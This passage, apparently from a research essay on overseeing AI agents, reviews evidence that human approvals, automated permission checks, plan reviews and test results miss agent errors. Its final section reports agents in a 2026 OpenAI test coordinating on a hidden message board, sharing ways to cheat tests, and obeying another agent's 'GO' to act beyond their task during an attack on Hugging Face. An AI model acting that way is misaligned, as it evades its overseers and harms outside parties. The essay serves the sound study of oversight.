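This applies even more to plans. According to Anthropic's documentation, the option for refusing a plan is "No, keep planning", and the user can then say what to change. A rejection rate of 39 percent means 0.64 rejections for every accepted plan, as one would expect if people often ask for one revision and then agree. Plans also involve choices about which reasonable people differ, unlike a command to list the files in a folder. Accepting a plan can also be the user's last decision for a while, because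 the first option on the prompt usually also stops the routine requests that would follow.

The 39 percent figure shows that users don't approve everything they're shown, but it doesn't mean they read plans thirteen times as carefully as commands.

### Requests that never appear

An approval rate covers only the requests that people see. A standing permission lets an agent take a type of action without asking again, and many users of Claude Code have granted very broad ones. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of its command-line version had written a rule that allowed some shell commands in advance. Anthropic says 5 percent allow any command, and another 43 percent allow programs such as Python to run freely. The second kind of rule is almost as broad as the first, because an agent can write a Python script that does nearly anything. At some point, 62 percent of users had also turned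 off the requests or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests turned off.

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, standing permissions cover 800 of them, and the user approves 194 of the other 200. The approval rate is 97 percent, but nobody has considered the 800 actions covered by standing permissions.

People may grant a standing permission sensibly, to save attention for riskier requests, or just to make the requests stop. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn tool makers against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the approvals may reflect fatigue. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) counted automatic approval as a factor in 80 of 290 incident reports, and explains that users would otherwise have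 had to answer hundreds of requests per session. Incident reports leave out the sessions in which it did no harm, so this share doesn't measure the risk of automatic approval.

People don't necessarily read requests more closely when they get fewer of them. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the assigned task. One group decided on every action. The other first set rules for four categories, such as spending money, and then saw 10.9 requests on average. The second group approved 67 percent of the excessive actions it was asked about, compared with 40 percent in the first. The comparison is imperfect because the rules influenced which requests appeared and Yan assigned all of the later recruits to the group with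 rules. Most of the rules also decided nothing in advance, since participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140.

Turning off approval requests does not always mean that supervision has ended. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and that the share rises with experience. Wu and colleagues note that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. These users may be watching the work and stepping in when needed, which would not show up in a record of approvals.

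### One dangerous command

To test whether people notice a bad approval request, Anthropic planted one in a study of 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research vendor, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command, which had no effect if approved. In total, 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it.

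Anthropic gave the same commands to the automated check in Claude Code's auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions in place of the user. It blocked 937 of them, or 89 percent. Anthropic's counts of where the two disagreed make it possible to fill in the rest:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Check blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Check allowed | 6 | 110 |

The testers would have added little protection beyond the check. They refused 15 percent of the commands that the check blocked but only 5 percent of those it allowed, so using both would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

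Testers caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. This supports the prediction that late items get less attention, but the size of the decline is uncertain. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people, and those who reached 50 requests may have been clicking quickly from the start. The same problem exaggerated the measured decline in analysts' accuracy over a day.

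Fatigue is also only one possible cause. Fifty harmless requests in a row are some evidence that the next will be harmless, so a person who reads it less closely may be responding to experience.

### Would people do better on their own projects?

The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, where a destructive command could not have damaged anything they cared about. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82 percent of respondents said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. The testers may therefore have been less careful than they would be with their own files. But they also knew someone was evaluating them, which tends to make people more careful.

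Anthropic also had a reason to want this result. It published the experiment to justify making auto mode the default, a change that lets its models work for longer without interruption. This doesn't make the counts wrong, but it makes independent evidence more valuable. The two studies closest to it found higher detection rates:

| Study | Bad requests per person | Share refused |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 in a session | 14% |
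| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 6 of 12 | 45% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 7 of 18 | 60% |

Neither study is a replication, since the participants, tasks and wording all differed. The rates fit the earlier finding that pilots miss more surprises when they have not yet met one, because people who see a bad request every minute or so learn to look for them. Real work is probably closer to Anthropic's experiment in how often bad requests appear. I expect detection on real projects to be poor, but the rate may not be 13.6 percent.

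Surveys give a more flattering picture. Of the 107 people whom Salerno and colleagues asked about approval requests, 48 percent said they read them carefully, 34 percent skimmed them and 21 percent approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Wu and colleagues found that 61 percent of developers who carefully review most or all of an agent's code often approve at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 percent of other developers. That difference could easily be chance. Careful review of one component is therefore weak evidence of careful review elsewhere. The least scrutinised type of action was access to the internet, outside services and connected tools, which 36 percent often approved without close review. In the purchasing system, that would include the inventory connector.

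In a 2026 blog post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Simon Willison accepts that constant requests wear people down and that the automated check is the better option. But he notes that it let through 11 percent of dangerous commands, and he asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about hidden malicious instructions. His example is a software package whose instructions tell the agent to run a second, harmful package before testing. Willison would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could do damage.

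### Wrong refusals count too

Comparing people with software requires both the share of bad actions each one stops and the share of good actions each one stops by mistake. The second figure matters because a check that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command but be useless. The results of the tester experiment cover only the share of bad actions stopped.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the automated check wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 actions from the company's own work and missed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone too far. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, these rates imply about 8 correct blocks and 40 wrong ones in every 10,000 actions. Anthropic concedes that the check is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully.

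An independent test produced less favourable results. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave three coding agents tasks such as deleting old files, where the agents were permitted to delete only some of the files. Claude Code's check approved 13 of 24 actions outside the permitted scope and blocked 19 of 52 within it. The checks in two rival products approved 80 and 93 percent of the out-of-scope actions.

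These actions were harder to judge than a clearly dangerous command, because most of them broke rules that nobody had told the agent or the check. When Yang and colleagues added a sentence stating the scope, Claude Code's check missed 8 percent of the same actions, compared with 67 percent in a repeat of the original test, and its wrong blocks fell from 42 to 2 percent. A person reading the original vague request might have done no better than the check. For the nightly job, such a sentence could limit reorders to items the company already stocks, from makers a buyer has approved.

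The same study shows that a catch rate can be misleading by itself. With a stronger model as the checker, Claude Code missed only 1 of the 24 out-of-scope actions. But the model refused to give a verdict in the second stage of the check, and Claude Code treats a missing verdict as a block. On a separate set of 224 permitted actions, wrong blocks rose from 23 to 134.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves, so those in manual mode may have been doing different work from those in auto mode. The percentages also depend on how readily the safety systems flag sessions in each mode.

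### From approvals to attention

Even a missed danger doesn't prove that somebody failed to read the request. Approving the command "python3 setup.py" authorises whatever the script contains, but the request doesn't display the script. In one of Hossain and colleagues' scenarios, an agent asks to send a report to an approved auditor, but the request doesn't reveal that the agent built the report from raw invoice data that the user said to keep private.

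When Hossain and colleagues added the user's original instructions and a full log of earlier steps, approvals of unsafe requests fell from 55 to 33 percent, and the median decision time rose from 16 to 39 seconds. People evidently used the extra information, though approvals of good requests also fell, from 92 to 88 percent.

Decision time is a better sign of attention than the decision itself, but it also needs careful interpretation. In the laboratory part of *Looks Fine to Me*, 36 programmers worked with an agent that sometimes introduced hidden defects. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, though some of the extra time presumably went into repairing the defect. Their confidence was little help, since they rated it 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79 percent of the tasks where they missed the defect.

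The evidence supports the fairly narrow conclusion that people engage more with a few summarised choices than with a long series of small actions, and that they often miss a bad action in such a series. Whether a good plan is evidence of good work is a separate question. Anthropic's figures don't include how long anyone looked at a plan, a command or a subagent's trace, so we can't use them to rank these components by attention.

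The purchasing company could learn more by logging, for each component, how many actions it took, how many led to a request, how long each request stayed open and whether the manager expanded the details. A request left open over lunch would look like careful reading, so the median time would be more useful than the average. The log would also include memory, with 20 uses a day and no requests.

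## What reviewers check in place of the work itself

A reviewer who can't read everything an agent did usually reads something shorter, such as the agent's plan, automated test results or a summary. The purchasing manager does this with every recommendation, reading two pages to judge a search that fills about forty. This can be sensible because the shorter document often contains evidence about the longer one, but some errors don't show in the shorter one at all.

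### Four shortcuts among experienced developers

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* is based on interviews with 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. The developers put work into instructions and plans before an agent started and reviewed the result afterwards, but they rarely watched the agent while it ran. Most never went out of their way to read its reasoning. When they became suspicious during a run, it was usually because of an indirect sign, such as the run taking unusually long.

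Their reviews of finished work relied on four shortcuts:

- They treated the plan as a reliable account of what the agent had done. One developer looked at the plan and the result and didn't care what happened in between.
- They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One argued that with good enough tests, nobody would need to look at the code at all.
- They skimmed summaries, stated reasons and the names of functions for anything odd.
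- They trusted the agent in areas they didn't know. One released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier.

Trust in unfamiliar areas is probably the riskiest of these, because developers then check least where they are least able to spot a mistake. The formula for the attention threshold suggests that they do this because the extra effort of reading unfamiliar code can outweigh its greater uncertainty, which should otherwise attract their attention.

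One developer gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when their answers agreed. Agreement is strong evidence only if the agents make mistakes independently. If each is wrong 10 percent of the time, both will be wrong in 1 percent of cases when their errors are independent, but that figure could be as high as 10 percent when the errors have a common cause, such as the same note in memory.

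Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, which also employed the researchers. The developers mostly gave agents small tasks, which are less worth watching, so people with longer tasks may behave differently. Not everyone took shortcuts every time, and one developer read every line of code that would become part of a larger system. The interviews describe habits but can't establish how many errors those habits let through.

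### An estimated price at the aquarium

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) measured missed errors in three studies of Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. Its screen shows the plan, a text log of each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots. Each study had only 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

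In the initial study, participants ran three tasks at once. One task was to calculate how much a family with two adults and children aged five and two would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets for four visits. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. The most common error, made in six attempts, was estimating the youth price when the agent couldn't find it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the right answer.

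The calculation itself is simple:

saving = 4 × (price of one visit) − (price of the passes)

If the agent overestimates the price of a child's daily ticket by 5 dollars, its estimate of the saving will be 20 dollars too high. The plan would still be sensible and the arithmetic right, so a participant who checked both would find nothing wrong.

The agent had also assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, which affects the price. Two participants noticed this, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. Another saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website but trusted it anyway.

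Reading the log didn't always help. In a pizza-ordering task, the participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to the cart and believed it, but the cart contained two. A log of this kind is the agent's own account of its actions, so some errors are visible only in the system it acted on. For the purchasing system, reviewers could check the order itself as well as the job's report that it was placed.

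### Three ways to summarise a trace

Many participants found the full trace too long and repetitive, so Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried three kinds of summary in another study. The Flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. The Citation summary explained the answer in a short text with links to screenshots. The Specification listed the requirements for a correct answer and the assumptions the agent had made, and showed whether the agent had met the requirements.

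Participants judged finished answers with each summary and could also open the full trace.

| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 7.1 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 4.9 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 9.0 minutes |

The error-finding rates are 9, 12 and 15 of 23 judgements, so a few different decisions could have changed the order. Each summary also had its own tasks, so some errors may have been easier to find. Participants took longest with the Specification and opened the full trace more often, which may explain part of its advantage.

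The reasons that participants gave are more informative than the ranking. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often wrote that the agent's steps seemed logical or resembled what they would have done themselves. But reasonable steps are weak evidence if most wrong answers have them too. Suppose that 20 percent of answers are wrong, and that the steps look reasonable for 95 percent of right answers and 80 percent of wrong ones. After seeing reasonable steps, the chance that the answer is wrong is

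(0.20 × 0.80) / (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.95) = 0.17

The reviewer has learned very little from the check, even if it felt thorough. An assumption such as "the family lives outside Washington" is more useful because the reviewer can compare it with something they know.

Participants seemed aware that the most pleasant display was not the most useful one. On average, they liked the original full trace least of the four displays. But the eight who also ranked the displays by how well they helped with checking put it slightly ahead of the Specification.

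### Faster and more confident

The last of the three studies tested an interface that combined the most promising features. Requirements and assumptions were listed beside the full trace, and clicking on one took the reader to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary one, and half of the answers were wrong.

| | Ordinary interface | New interface |
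|---|---|---|
| All answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% |
| Time taken when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The rise from 73 to 77 percent is a difference of two judgements out of 48. The published figures imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface, so both extra correct judgements came from accepting right answers.

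Participants who caught an error did so about 15 percent faster, but the sample was so small that the margin of error includes no improvement. Across all answers, the average time fell only from 233 to 221 seconds. At that rate, an hour of review would cover less than one additional answer.

The increase in misplaced confidence is more worrying. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green tick beside each completed requirement contributed to it. They had prepared the lists by hand, following the agent's trace, so a requirement got a tick whenever the agent reported completing it, even if it hadn't. A purchasing manager who saw a tick beside "compare certification" would know only that the agent reported making the comparison.

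Real reviewers might do worse than these participants. Many of the 12 did the task themselves in the browser, and several said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday life.

### A defect that passes its tests

Passing tests seem like firmer evidence than a plan because they come from running the code. In the laboratory part of *Looks Fine to Me*, the 36 programmers each did six short tasks with an agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct; in two, it had a defect that made the automated checks fail; and in two, it had a defect but still passed the checks. The programmers were told in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

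Participants resolved 28 of the 71 hidden defects with recorded outcomes, and they were usually confident even when they failed. The researchers traced how far each review got:

| How the review ended | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The participant relied on the automated checks alone | 6 |
| The participant made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| The participant tested a plausible but unrelated risk | 5 |
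| The participant produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| The participant recognised the defect but did not resolve it | 4 |
| The participant resolved the defect | 28 |

Participants did something beyond the required checks in 65 of the 71 tasks, so inactivity explains few of the failures. Most of those who failed never ran a test that could have revealed the defect.

The defect that people missed most often was in code for merging overlapping classes in the same room. Only one of 12 participants resolved it. Two classes overlap if the next one starts before the current one ends, so the code should have merged them when

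next start < current end

The agent wrote ≤ instead of <. The difference matters only when one class starts at exactly the moment the other ends:

| Current class | Next class | Correct result | Result of the agent's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00–10:00 | 9:30–10:30 | Merge | Merge |
| 9:00–10:00 | 10:30–11:30 | Keep separate | Keep separate |
| 9:00–10:00 | 10:00–11:00 | Keep separate | Merge |

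The error appears only with back-to-back classes. A participant who tried one pair of overlapping classes and one pair with a gap between them would have seen both possible results and had good reason to feel satisfied. The participants spent an average of 8.7 minutes on this task and rated their confidence at 4.1 out of 5.

In a billing task, the agent's code ignored refunds, so a charge of 50 dollars and a refund of 50 left a balance of 50 instead of zero. Nine of 12 participants resolved this defect, in an average of 6.1 minutes. It was probably easier because the right test is almost obvious when the task is about refunds. The purchasing system could have a harder kind of error, such as excluding makers that deliver in exactly ten days when the rule excludes only those that take longer. Testing it with makers that deliver in five and fifteen days would not reveal the mistake.

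Seeing the agent fail may have made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects (50 percent) when the task came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9 percent) when one correct task came in between. This fits the prediction that people pay more attention after recent trouble, but the 11 tasks came from only six people. Participants who had not yet seen a visible failure resolved 39 percent. If the extra care had just worn off, the rate should have returned to about that level, so chance or differences between the groups probably exaggerated the drop to 9 percent.

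An explanation from the AI may not help reviewers judge whether a test is good. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) reports an experiment in which 86 Python programmers judged assertions, which are statements in a program about what should be true when it runs. They judged correct assertions with 74 percent accuracy and incorrect ones with 49 percent, and were about equally confident in both cases. Explanations in ordinary language brought no overall benefit.

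### What the tests cover, and who checks the tests

A passing test is direct evidence only about the code it runs. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Moran, 2026) examined 4,882 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that others can review before they become part of a program, from five programming agents. Existing tests ran 61.5 percent of the changed lines in Java but only 27 percent in Python. In 65 percent of the Python pull requests, existing tests ran none of the changed lines.

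Agents can write additional tests, but these don't always increase coverage. Among pull requests that changed both code and tests, the agent's tests increased coverage in 36 percent of those in Java and 23 percent of those in Python. Even high coverage wouldn't ensure that the tests catch errors. Any test with two classes in the same room would run the faulty comparison in the example above, but most such tests would pass.

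Somebody therefore has to review the tests, and the best evidence on whether people do this comes from code written mainly by humans. Spadini and colleagues (2018) examined more than 300,000 reviews from three large projects. They found that test files were as prone to defects as production files, which contain the program itself, but received less discussion. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Test Code Review in the Era of GitHub Actions*, repeated the analysis on six other projects:

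| Contents of the pull request | Production files with comments | Test files with comments |
|---|---|---|
| Both types of file | 36% | 27% |
| Only one type of file | 39% | 38% |

Reviewers commented on tests almost as often as on production code when a pull request contained only one of the two. When it contained both, tests received fewer comments. Similarly, the priority an analyst gives a firm depends on the other firms on the analyst's list. These were ordinary reviews rather than controlled experiments, and reviewers may read a file without commenting on it.

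Sun and colleagues also examined whether comments shifted away from tests after projects started running their checks automatically. Across all six projects, the shift was not statistically significant. Without one unusual project, the odds of a comment being on production code rather than test code rose immediately by about 39 percent, with no clear trend afterwards. The researchers excluded that project after seeing the initial result, so this is only tentative evidence that automated checks make people less interested in the tests.

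### The order on the screen

Reviewers may also read some items more carefully than others because of their position in a list. Popular code review tools show files in alphabetical order, which is unrelated to risk. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of file order in a controlled experiment on human-written code. They gave 106 participants five files to review, with one defect planted in the first file and another in the last. For about half of the participants, they swapped those two files.

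| Defect | Found when first | Found when last |
|---|---|---|
| An unchecked boundary case | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| A missing "break" command | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

Only the difference for the boundary defect was statistically significant. Fregnan and colleagues report 64 percent lower odds of finding it. Odds are the number of people who found the defect divided by the number who didn't, so the detection rate itself fell by less, from 61 to 36 percent. Participants kept the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. Yet nearly three quarters thought the file's position had not affected whether they found the boundary defect.

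This defect was like the one in the class schedule. Customers at level 2 should have received a discount, but the code gave it only to those above level 2. Far more people found this defect than the schedule one, even when it was in the last file. The people and tasks differed too much for a close comparison, but one likely reason is that a comment directly above the faulty line stated the rule. Similarly, investors reacted sooner to changes in a firm's report when they had the old version at hand.

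The effect looks much smaller in ordinary projects. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, analysed 330,343 pull requests and found that 56.7 percent of files in first position later needed bug fixes, compared with 61.5 percent of those in thirtieth. Alphabetical order tends to group similar files, so position may not have caused all of this difference.

The number of files had a clearer effect on how much reviewers commented. Each additional file reduced the odds that any given file would receive a comment by about 8.7 percent, so ten more files would reduce those odds by about 60 percent (0.913¹⁰ ≈ 0.40). But files with more comments were no less likely to need bug fixes later. People may comment most on difficult code, so the number of comments is a poor measure of whether anybody understood it.

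### Do people review agents' code differently?

At first sight, people seem to review code by agents far less than code by other people. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, studied 33,596 pull requests by agents and found that 61 percent had no recorded review. AI alone reviewed 59 percent of the rest, so people took part in reviewing about 16 percent of the total.

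But in projects that received pull requests from both agents and people, the researchers found that a person reviewed 30 percent of the agents' pull requests and 31 percent of those by people. The low overall figure may therefore reflect the kinds of projects that use agents more than how reviewers treat agents' work.

The comments did differ in content. In the same projects, 26 percent of human comments on agents' work were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix an error, compared with 2 percent of comments on people's work. A reviewer who tells an agent to fix a failing test has taken part in the review but may not have examined the code. Reviewers can also read code without commenting, so these data can't establish how much code people inspected.

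Reviewers report being stricter with AI. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, who said they relied less on test coverage when approving changes by AI than when approving changes by people. For AI changes, 55 percent considered their own reasoning through the critical cases sufficient evidence, compared with 29 percent for changes by people. If they still had doubts, 44 percent would block a change by AI, while 19 percent would block one by a person.

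Reviewers' behaviour gives some support for this. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations and found that people went through 11.8 percent more rounds of review for AI-generated code, but the extra rounds could reflect either stricter reviewers or worse code. Rahman and colleagues describe a controlled experiment in which Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers whether they would accept changes labelled as the work of a human or an AI. The label had no clear effect, but developers accepted more incorrect changes when the code was more complex. Intending to review carefully may therefore not lead to better decisions when the work is hard to read.

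### Which evidence stands in for which component

The same substitutions could occur throughout the purchasing system:

| What the manager relies on | What goes unread | An error the manager could miss |
|---|---|---|
| A sensible plan | The research subagent's trace | The subagent can't find a price and estimates it |
| The status "Succeeded" | The nightly job's trace | The job orders the wrong pipettes |
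| Plausible stock figures in the recommendation | The inventory connector's calls and answers | The connector supplies last month's figures |
| A recommendation that seems complete | Memory | An old delivery rule has excluded the best maker |

The evidence is strongest for reviewers checking the plan instead of the trace, since the interviews describe this habit and the browser studies found errors that it lets through. The research on passing tests supports the comparison with the nightly job, although the job's status is even weaker evidence than a test because it may show only whether the job finished. The rows on the connector and memory are extrapolations, because none of these studies measured whether people review either one.

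Memory also differs from the other components because it can affect everything the manager reads instead of the memory itself. If the coordinating model loads the April note before it starts, the plan may already limit the search to makers that deliver within ten days. The research would then follow the plan, the recommendation would match the research, and a second agent with the same memory would agree. Checking these documents against each other would make the manager more confident but wouldn't help them find the note.

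A list of assumptions is the most promising substitute here, because a buyer could recognise "only makers that deliver within ten days" as wrong. The browser studies give only limited grounds for optimism, because the researchers wrote those lists by hand. A model that treats the April note as a settled company rule might not list it as an assumption. The manager could check for such omissions by comparing a few lists with the memory file.

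## Subagents and delegated processes

The research subagent read forty web pages, but the purchasing manager sees them only through two summaries, the subagent's report and the coordinating model's recommendation. These summaries omit most of the material, and they can also omit how sure the subagent was.

### How a doubt turns into a fact

Suppose the company buys only pipettes with a certain calibration certificate. For one maker, the subagent finds a data sheet that confirms the certificate for last year's model, a product page for the current model that doesn't mention it, and a reseller who lists the current model as certified. Suppose this evidence makes it 60 percent likely that the current model is certified.

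| Stage | What it contains about the certificate | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Subagent's trace | All three sources, and the conclusion "probably certified" | Nothing |
| Subagent's report | "Certified: yes (reseller)" | The other two sources and the word "probably" |
| Recommendation | "All three candidates are certified" | The reseller |
| Approved purchase | The maker's name | The certificate |

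The buyer approves the purchase, and from then on the nightly job reorders from this maker without anyone asking about the certificate again.

*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) describes this sequence in general terms. An agent may have several plausible answers, but the next component needs one concrete input, such as a single value in a form, so the agent has to commit before it has resolved the doubt. The harm comes later, when other components treat the value as settled. A search query can hide doubt about what the user wanted in the same way, and a chosen plan can hide doubt about whether it will work.

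If the other two candidates are each 95 percent likely to be certified, and the three are independent, the chance that the sentence in the recommendation is true is

0.60 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.54

The manager also can't tell which candidate to check. Checking the doubtful one would reveal a missing certificate 40 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for checking one of the three at random. Passing on a percentage with each answer would help if the percentages were accurate, but Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) note in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that language models frequently misstate their confidence. A link to the reseller's page would be safer, because the buyer could judge the source directly.

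Information also gets lost on the way down, when the coordinating model writes the subagent's instructions. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) estimates how often a handoff between agents goes off target. One of its sources is 330 traces from ChatDev, a system in which several agents write software together. Human or automated labels marked a misalignment between agents in 62.1 percent of these traces, and the median trace had 14 handoffs. If each handoff independently stays on target with probability μ, then

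μ¹⁴ = 1 − 0.621, so μ = 0.933

*Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* estimates that instructions stay on target at each handoff with probability 0.933 and 0.946 in the two systems with the most informative data. At a rate of 0.94, instructions would stay on target through three layers of subagents, which Claude Code allows by default, 83 percent of the time (0.94³). This figure is only a rough guide because real handoffs are unlikely to be independent, as a vague request can spoil all of them at once.

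### Where systems with several agents fail

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-known classification of such failures. It sorts them into 14 types, using traces from seven systems. About 44 percent of the failures came from system design, 32 percent from misalignment between agents and 24 percent from verification. Agents assigned to verify the work often checked it only superficially.

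These shares depend on what one counts. A single trace can contain several types of failure, and *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* reports each of the three categories in 53 to 58 percent of the traces. Their ranking is therefore less informative than the fact that all three are common.

The 2025 classification also omits many problems that arise when people build, connect and maintain these systems. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) collected failures from GitHub, where developers share code and report faults, and found that 63 percent belonged to types with no counterpart in the classification. A closer review of 50 of these failures put the share at 78 percent. The two methods disagreed on 14 of the 50, so the exact share is uncertain, but both estimates are over half.

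Even a successful run can contain errors. Huang, Narechania and Sinha (2026), in *MASIF*, used an AI judge to look for local errors in 1,828 traces. These are errors that do not decide the outcome by themselves, such as a failed tool call or an invented detail. The judge found at least one in 140 of the 258 successful runs, or 54 percent. A manager who checked only the final answer would miss these errors.

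Most of the errors were trivial, or the agent that made them corrected or worked around them. But agents carried 17.6 percent of the errors forward unrepaired, and 23 percent in the successful runs. A coordinating agent stepped in after only 9.8 percent of the errors, and a peer agent repaired only 1.4 percent. These low rates are a reason not to count the coordinating model as a reviewer of its subagents.

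Two people audited 45 of the traces, and both agreed with the judge on 64 of the 73 errors they reviewed. They also found 21 errors that the judge missed, so the true number is probably higher. But many of the runs used older models such as GPT-4o, and only 14 percent succeeded. Current systems may make fewer errors or repair more of them.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the errors mattered. They reran each task from the point of an error, once with the error corrected and once without the correction. In one system, 47 percent of failed runs succeeded when rerun with the correction, compared with 1 percent without it. The benefit was clear in four of seven setups, but not in the two closest to the research subagent's work, which involved answering questions by searching for information, possibly because a long search has so many opportunities for error that correcting one rarely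 rescues it.

### Tracing a failure to one step

When a run fails, the overseer wants to know which agent was responsible and at which step. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines the decisive error as the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed. The first visible symptom may come much later. In the certificate example, the decisive error is the subagent's unqualified "yes", but the first visible symptom could be a laboratory returning the pipettes.

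*CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) introduces a method that works backwards from the final result. It follows handoffs between agents, and numbers and phrases that recur from step to step, to select the steps a language model should examine. The table shows how often the model then identified the right agent and the exact step.

| Failed runs | Average steps | Right agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|---|
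| Who&When, automatically generated systems | 8.7 | 71% | 52% |
| Who&When, hand-built systems | 51.6 | 66% | 33% |
| LongRCA | 156 | 52% | 22–24% |

The rows differ in more than length. Claude Sonnet 5.5 handled the first two sets and had the correct answers to the original tasks, while two other models handled the last set without those answers. On the long runs, the models came within five steps of the error about a third of the time and missed by 35 steps on average.

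When Luo and colleagues gave the models the complete text of the long runs, accuracy fell to between 18 and 19 percent. The seaweed farmers also needed a summary more than raw data.

An overseer's task is harder than this test, in which every run had failed and the models were told so. The purchasing manager first has to suspect that something is wrong. Tracing a failure is laborious for people too. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), three annotators read complete traces and discussed every case that any of them found uncertain until all three agreed. A manager who has only the two-page recommendation lacks most of the information the annotators needed.

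The next table compares these locations with the usual display.

| Where the error arises | Evidence | What the overseer normally sees |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to a subagent | About 5 to 7 percent of handoffs go off target | The subagent's name and a few words about its task |
| The subagent's own steps | Failed tool calls and wrong actions make up 47.5 percent of the local errors that Huang and colleagues found | The coordinating model's version of the result |
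| Checks by other agents | Verification accounts for 24 percent of failures in the data from Cemri and colleagues | A statement that the check passed |
| The final output | It often contains only the symptom | The full text |

### The agents that were supposed to be alone

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The most detailed outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

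OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them left messages for each other in an internal service for installing software. Between 8 and 13 July, they posted more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

At first, most of the messages were requests for help. Later, agents shared ways to cheat on their tests and assigned each other work. One agent sent roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. When METR sampled 30 agents at random, 9 had received work that originated with that agent. An overseer who listed the agents as separate components, as the earlier table does for the purchasing system, would have left out the message board, a component nobody had designed.

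The board also changed how agents treated their own doubts. One agent paused because it reasoned that an action was outside its task. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated the message as authorisation. Its doubt about permission was lost in a handoff, as the doubt about the certificate was.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains how the communication came to light:

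| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During a training run, an agent leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file |
| Late May | An internal team notices an agent using a message board |
| 4 July | Heavy activity by agents causes an outage of the service |
| 5–8 July | The security team responds and rebuilds the service, which happens to erase the board |
| 8 July | Agents start a new board |
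| 19 July | A security alert about unusual use of credentials leads to an investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the activity to the attack on Hugging Face |

The alert came 68 days after the first note. Somebody at OpenAI had noticed part of the problem within about two weeks, but the leaders who handled the outage did not know about the board or understand its significance. Investors made a similar mistake when they knew Callaway's news but were slow to apply it to Coastcast. The outage and the alert were both side effects of the agents' activity, and neither depended on anyone reading the agents' messages.

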